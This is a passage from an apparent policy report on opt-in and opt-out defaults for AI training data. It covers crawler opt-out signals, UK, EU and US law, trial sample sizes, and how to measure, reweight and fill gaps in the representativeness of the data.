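```

The signal remains voluntary, and the companies have given different dates for honouring it, according to *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

Under the proposal, rules already in a robots.txt file do not count as the shared signal, so a site owner who blocked GPTBot in 2023 has to add the new lines. Most owners will not, but a hosting company can add them to every customer's file in a day, so the proposal could increase the influence of vendor defaults. A rule for all crawlers does not count as the signal either, which removes one source of error from future surveys.

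### Britain, personal data and the United States

The British government consulted on four options: no change, licences in all cases, a broad data mining exception without an opt-out, and a broad exception with one. It preferred the last, but only 3% of more than 10,000 respondents agreed, and in March 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that the government "no longer has a preferred option", as Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026) reports. DLA Piper (2026) concludes that there is now no proposal for an exception for AI training, though Osborne Clarke's *Opted out* (2026) notes that all four options remain on the table. People with a stake in copyright are the most likely to answer a consultation about it, so the 3% figure reflects organised opposition and is weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

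The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that people's rights do not outweigh, though people may object. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that legitimate interest can cover AI training in some cases. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta had announced its plan and let users object or make their posts private. The court decided in urgent proceedings, after only a summary examination.

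European law has so far allowed an opt-out rule with advance notice for public posts. This works less well for people without an account who appear in someone else's posts, because they receive no notice. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing the legitimate-interest basis for AI training into the regulation, along with an unconditional right to object.

The United States gives copyright owners no general right to opt out of AI training. Courts ask whether the training is "fair use", and if it is, the copying is not infringement even if the owner refused. In June 2025, two federal judges in California found fair use in cases about models trained on books, though for different reasons.

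Some members of Congress want an opt-in rule. Senators Peter Welch and Ben Ray Luján introduced the AI CONSENT Act in 2024. It would have required online platforms to get informed consent before training on customers' data, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. In July 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue companies for using their personal data or copyrighted works without express prior consent.

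### Testing a default before everyone has it

A developer or platform can measure a default's effect by giving different versions to randomly chosen accounts. The number of accounts needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²,

where *p* is the starting rate and *d* the smallest change worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If 10% of users refuse now and a change of one percentage point matters, each group needs 16 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.01² = 14,400 people.

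Comparing opt-in with opt-out takes far fewer people than comparing two wordings of the same notice. About 45 people in each group are enough to detect a 30-point gap around a rate of 50%, but small differences, or differences within groups, require thousands of people. To detect a one-point change among minority-language users who make up a fifth of accounts, a company needs 72,000 accounts per version, or a sample that deliberately oversamples those users.

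The count has to include everyone who received a version, even people who never opened the notice, because the default affects them most. A hosting company should assign each customer account, rather than each site, to a single version, since one owner may run dozens of sites and treat them all alike.

The opt-out version raises an ethical problem because it collects data from people who have not agreed. The company can avoid most of this problem by recording only users' settings during the trial and keeping their data out of training until it has chosen a rule and notified everyone.

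The trial should also test whether people understand the setting. A month after the start, the company can ask a few hundred randomly chosen people in each group whether their current setting allows it to train on their data, then compare their answers with their actual settings. If two versions bring in similar amounts of data, the one with fewer mistaken answers is better.

A trial cannot reproduce the effect of a public controversy on how many people refuse. Australians refused the opt-out health record about five times as often in the national rollout as in the regional trials. A company should therefore measure refusals again after launch and have a plan in case the rate is several times higher than in its trial.

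### Comparing the data with a benchmark

Measuring representativeness requires outside data on the size of each group. A company can often get this data from account records for its own users and from a census for the general population. For websites, Lawenda recommends that authorities draw random samples from domain registries instead of using lists based on Common Crawl. He also wants them to report vendor defaults separately from site owners' own decisions.

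Using two benchmarks separates the effect of the rule from the effect of who uses the product. In the chatbot example, people who write in a minority language were 20% of users but 7.7% of participants under the opt-in rule. Suppose that they make up 30% of the country's population. Their share of the data is then about a quarter of what it should be:

7.7 ÷ 30 = (7.7 ÷ 20) × (20 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.38 × 0.67 ≈ 0.26.

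The first factor comes from the consent rule and the second from low use of the chatbot. Even a perfect consent rule would leave the group at two-thirds of its proper share.

A company should also check at least one trait that it did not use to define the groups. For example, it may know from its servers that 20% of all users dictate their messages. If the share among participants is far from 20% after the company corrects for language, something other than language is affecting who takes part.

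### Reweighting and its limits

The standard correction weights each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the data. Minority-language participants get a weight of 20 ÷ 7.7 = 2.6, and the others get 80 ÷ 92.3 = 0.87. When estimating an average, the developer counts each person that many times. In training, the developer can draw texts from the smaller group 2.6 times as often as it would without weighting.

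Weighting makes estimates less precise, because more depends on fewer people. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula gives the effective sample size:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = (Σ*w*)² ÷ Σ*w*²,

where *w* is each person's weight. Here it comes to about 82% of the real sample, so 104,000 participants are worth about 86,000. That is a modest loss. If a group made up 5% of users but only 0.25% of the data, its weight would be 20 and the effective sample just over half the real one. In training, such a weight would also mean repeating the same few texts often enough to risk memorisation.

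The larger problem is that weighting works only if the participants in a group are typical of it. In the chatbot example, 60% of minority-language users and 10% of the others dictate their messages. Suppose that only 2% of the minority-language users who dictate opt in, compared with 7% of those who type. The group's participation rate is still 4%, but only 30% of its participants dictate, even though 60% of the group does.

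| | Share of users who dictate |
|---|---|
| True figure | 20% |
| Participants, unweighted | 11.5% |
| Participants, weighted by language | 14% |

Weighting removes less than a third of the error. It counts each minority-language participant 2.6 times, but most of these participants type. The weights and the effective sample size are the same as before, so the company can't detect the remaining error from either. Dividing users into smaller groups helps only if the company has recorded a trait that explains who takes part, and account records seldom include attitudes to privacy.

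### Filling the gaps

The company can learn about missing people by approaching some of them again. In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed taking a random sample of the people who had not answered a survey and making a much greater effort to reach them. A chatbot company could pay 500 minority-language users who had not opted in to answer a few questions, without asking for their conversations. If 61% of them dictate, the estimate for the whole group is

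0.04 × 30% + 0.96 × 61% ≈ 60%,

which is correct. The method needs nearly everyone in the second sample to reply, or the original problem returns on a smaller scale. People who refused outright should not get repeated requests.

Some gaps require new data rather than better estimates. A paid panel can write, speak or rate answers in a language the volunteers rarely use. Panels are seldom random samples, though, and the Facebook data experiment suggests a low fee would attract mainly younger and poorer people. The company can set quotas for age and income, or pay more where recruitment is slow.

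Licensing is better suited to books, news and reference works that are missing from training data. Since December 2025, Really Simple Licensing, a protocol supported mainly by American publishers and network companies, has let websites state their terms and prices in a form that crawlers can read. This could help owners who would refuse free use but accept payment. But Keller warns that intermediaries could end up charging for access to much of the open web.

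Owners may also have good reasons to refuse a licence. Hutiri and colleagues point out that a developer can train on a music catalogue once, generate synthetic recordings with the resulting model, and no longer need the originals. Owners are more likely to accept a contract that restricts synthetic data or pays for continued use. A developer that wants balanced data should also start with the groups and subjects missing from its data, since the publishers that are easiest to license from may supply more of what it already has.

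### Signs that a default is failing

Whoever sets a default should decide before launch which figures would lead them to change it. Otherwise a developer can call almost any participation rate a success, by treating a high rate as evidence that users approve or a low rate as evidence that it respects their privacy.

| Sign | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Few people refuse, but many say no when asked directly | People do not know about the setting | Ask everyone, with no answer preselected |
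| Refusals jump after a news report | The original notice did not reach people | Notify users again and pause training on the affected data |
| One group is less than 0.8 times as likely to take part as the others | The overall rate hides a gap | Find out why, then recruit or license |
| Many people delete chats or use temporary ones but leave training on | They object to some uses and not to others | Offer separate choices for sensitive conversations |
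| People opt out and soon opt back in | Refusing costs them a feature they need | Separate the feature from consent |
| Site owners cannot say what their platform has preset | The disclosure is not working | Ask at sign-up and remind existing customers |
| A known figure is still wrong after weighting | Participants differ from others within their groups | Follow up a random sample of the missing people |

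The threshold of 0.8 is a convention that American regulators use to screen hiring for discrimination. A company that needs accurate data on a small group may want a stricter threshold.
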